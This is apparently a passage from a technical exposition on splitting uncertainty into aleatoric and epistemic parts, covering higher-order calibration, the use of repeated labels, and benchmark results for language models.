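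| Information about the secret letter | Probability of deliberate insertion if the file name matches | Lowest possible error rate over all cases |
|---|---|---|
| The exact letter | 96% | 1.9% |
| A range of four letters | 87% | 7.4% |
| A range of eight letters | 76% | 14.5% |

The cases are the same in all three rows. Only the judge's information differs, and that changes the amount of uncertainty that no judge with the same information could remove.

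This objection doesn't make the split useless, but anyone reporting it needs to specify the information in the input, the set of rules the model can represent, and the kind of data that could still arrive. In the number task, these are the input x, straight lines with Gaussian noise, and further pairs from the same source. Once these are fixed, "aleatoric" has a definite meaning for the statistician. For a language model, all of these are easy to specify except the set of rules.

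### What a valid test needs

A single outcome per input isn't enough to test a split. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The scans for which it predicts 50% may all be genuinely ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't tell which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the labels are "yes" and half are "no" in both cases.

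There are two ways around this. One is to construct the task so that the outcome's distribution is known, as in the number task or ProbabilityBench. The other is to collect several independent outcomes for each input. Sampling a language model repeatedly doesn't provide these outcomes, because its answers come from its own predictive distribution and not from the process it is predicting.

Dai and colleagues knew the exact probability for each case, so they could measure how far a model's prediction was from it without relying on a single random outcome. More examples didn't always help. In a task about whether a journal accepts a paper, going from zero to 50 examples in the prompt raised the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions from 0.199 to 0.411 nats. For Jev, a model built specifically to output probabilities, it fell from 0.248 to 0.203.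 A formula may correctly imply that a Bayesian learner's uncertainty shrinks with more examples, but Luna's predictions got worse. The benchmark covers only yes-or-no outcomes, and its comparison of language models scores the whole prediction, so it doesn't yet test the two formulas against each other.

### What pairs of outcomes reveal

Now suppose two doctors independently label each X-ray. If every scan is ambiguous, the doctors disagree on about half of them. If every scan is clear but the model can't tell which kind it is, the doctors never disagree.

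Let p be a scan's true probability of "yes", which varies from scan to scan within the 50% group. Both doctors say yes with probability p² and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over the group gives both parts of the variance split:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} = \tfrac12\Pr(\text{labels differ}) \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}} = \Pr(\text{both yes}) - \Pr(\text{yes})^2$$

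If every scan is ambiguous, these are 0.25 and 0. If every scan is clear, they are 0 and 0.25.

The same idea works for numerical outputs. If each input has two independent outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, half the average of $(y_1 - y_2)^2$ equals the average noise variance, whatever the noise distribution. For Gaussian noise with a variance of 4, 200 pairs would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.4. The covariance between the two outputs across the group gives the epistemic variance.

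Ahdritz and colleagues turn this into a general standard for labels, which they call higher-order calibration. The model outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, such as "half of these scans are at 0% and half at 100%". It meets the standard if the true probabilities follow that distribution among all the inputs that receive the same output. They prove that the aleatoric term then equals the true noise averaged over those inputs. The result holds for entropy, variance and any other concave measure of spread, and the proof does not require the model to be Bayesian or to contain the right rule.

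But the guarantee applies only to group averages. A model that ignores the X-rays and outputs the correct overall distribution for every patient would pass. Epistemic uncertainty also means something slightly different here, namely the variation among inputs that the model treats alike.

The variance formula is easier to check than the entropy formula. Having k outcomes per input determines the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ, so two outcomes are enough for variance, which contains no power of p higher than p². Entropy isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of outcomes determines it exactly, just as Johnson and colleagues' pairs didn't determine mutual information. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that it can be approximated, but in their guarantee, halving the permitted error takes about 2.6 times as many outcomes per input, and the predicted frequencies of those outcomes also have to be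 much more accurate.

They tested the method on 10,000 small photographs, each with at least 50 human labels, and used half of the photographs to calibrate an image classifier. The error in the estimated aleatoric entropy fell as they used more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped.

Treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities would also be a mistake. Even if every scan is ambiguous, labelling each one twice gives some scans 0% "yes", some 50% and some 100%, which looks like variation between scans. Dai and colleagues measured this effect with known probabilities and found that, with few labels per input, a model could predict the observed frequencies well and still be far from the distribution of the true probabilities. The formulas for pairs avoid this error by accounting for the sampling noise, as the correction for leftover noise does in the variance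 of average answers.

Variance is therefore easier to verify than entropy when outcomes can be repeated, but it isn't necessarily the better measure. Epistemic variance still misses disagreement about the noise, so the test on pairs would not reveal that a model can't tell low-noise inputs from high-noise ones with the same mean. The test also needs repeated outcomes, which a laboratory can get by measuring a molecule twice but which don't exist for a patient's illness.

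### More than two kinds of uncertainty

Some researchers would rather divide uncertainty by its cause, since different causes call for different remedies. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, distinguish three causes: ambiguity in the question, gaps in the model's knowledge and randomness in decoding. They aim to measure ambiguity by the entropy of the model's answers to five paraphrases of the question, knowledge gaps by the entropy of answers from five fine-tuned variants of the model, and decoding randomness by the entropy of five answers sampled from the original model. They suggest asking for clarification when the question is ambiguous, looking something up when the model lacks knowledge, and changing the sampling settings when the uncertainty comes from decoding.

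They tested how well each score identified wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance:

| Test | Paraphrases | Model variants | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Factual questions, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| School mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| School mathematics, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The scores behave differently, so a single total would hide information. But it is doubtful that each score measures the kind of uncertainty it is named for. The "knowledge" score did no better than chance on factual questions, where missing knowledge should matter most. One of the paper's examples of input ambiguity is the question of which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. That question has only one sensible reading, so if rewording it changes the answer, the model more likely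 doesn't know. Taparia and colleagues also acknowledge that their three scores overlap and don't add up to a total. *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (2025) uses four sources of uncertainty and also had mixed results. Two of its four estimators were clearly better than the others at identifying questions on which models were unreliable.

Another option is to ignore the distinction between kinds of uncertainty and choose a score for each task. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, the methods that were best at detecting wrong predictions lost their advantage when the test measured accuracy after abstention, because their predictions were less accurate to begin with. A user who only wants to know when to abstain can test how well each score works for that, without deciding whether the uncertainty is aleatoric.

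For regression, a finer split can still add up exactly. Suppose we are unsure whether the rule in the number task is a line or a quadratic curve. Applying the law of total variance twice gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta, M)]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[\mathrm{Var}(m(\theta) \mid M)]}_{\text{unknown coefficients}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M(\mathbb{E}[y \mid M])}_{\text{unknown family}}$$

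where M is the family of rules. At x = −14, say the two families are equally plausible and the noise variance is 4. The line predicts a mean of 17 with an epistemic variance of 15, and the curve predicts 27 with 400. The three parts are then 4, 207.5 and 25. If the user could tell us that the rule is a line, the total would fall from 236.5 to 19. Mutual information splits in the same way, into what an outcome would reveal about the family and what it would reveal about the coefficients once the family is known.
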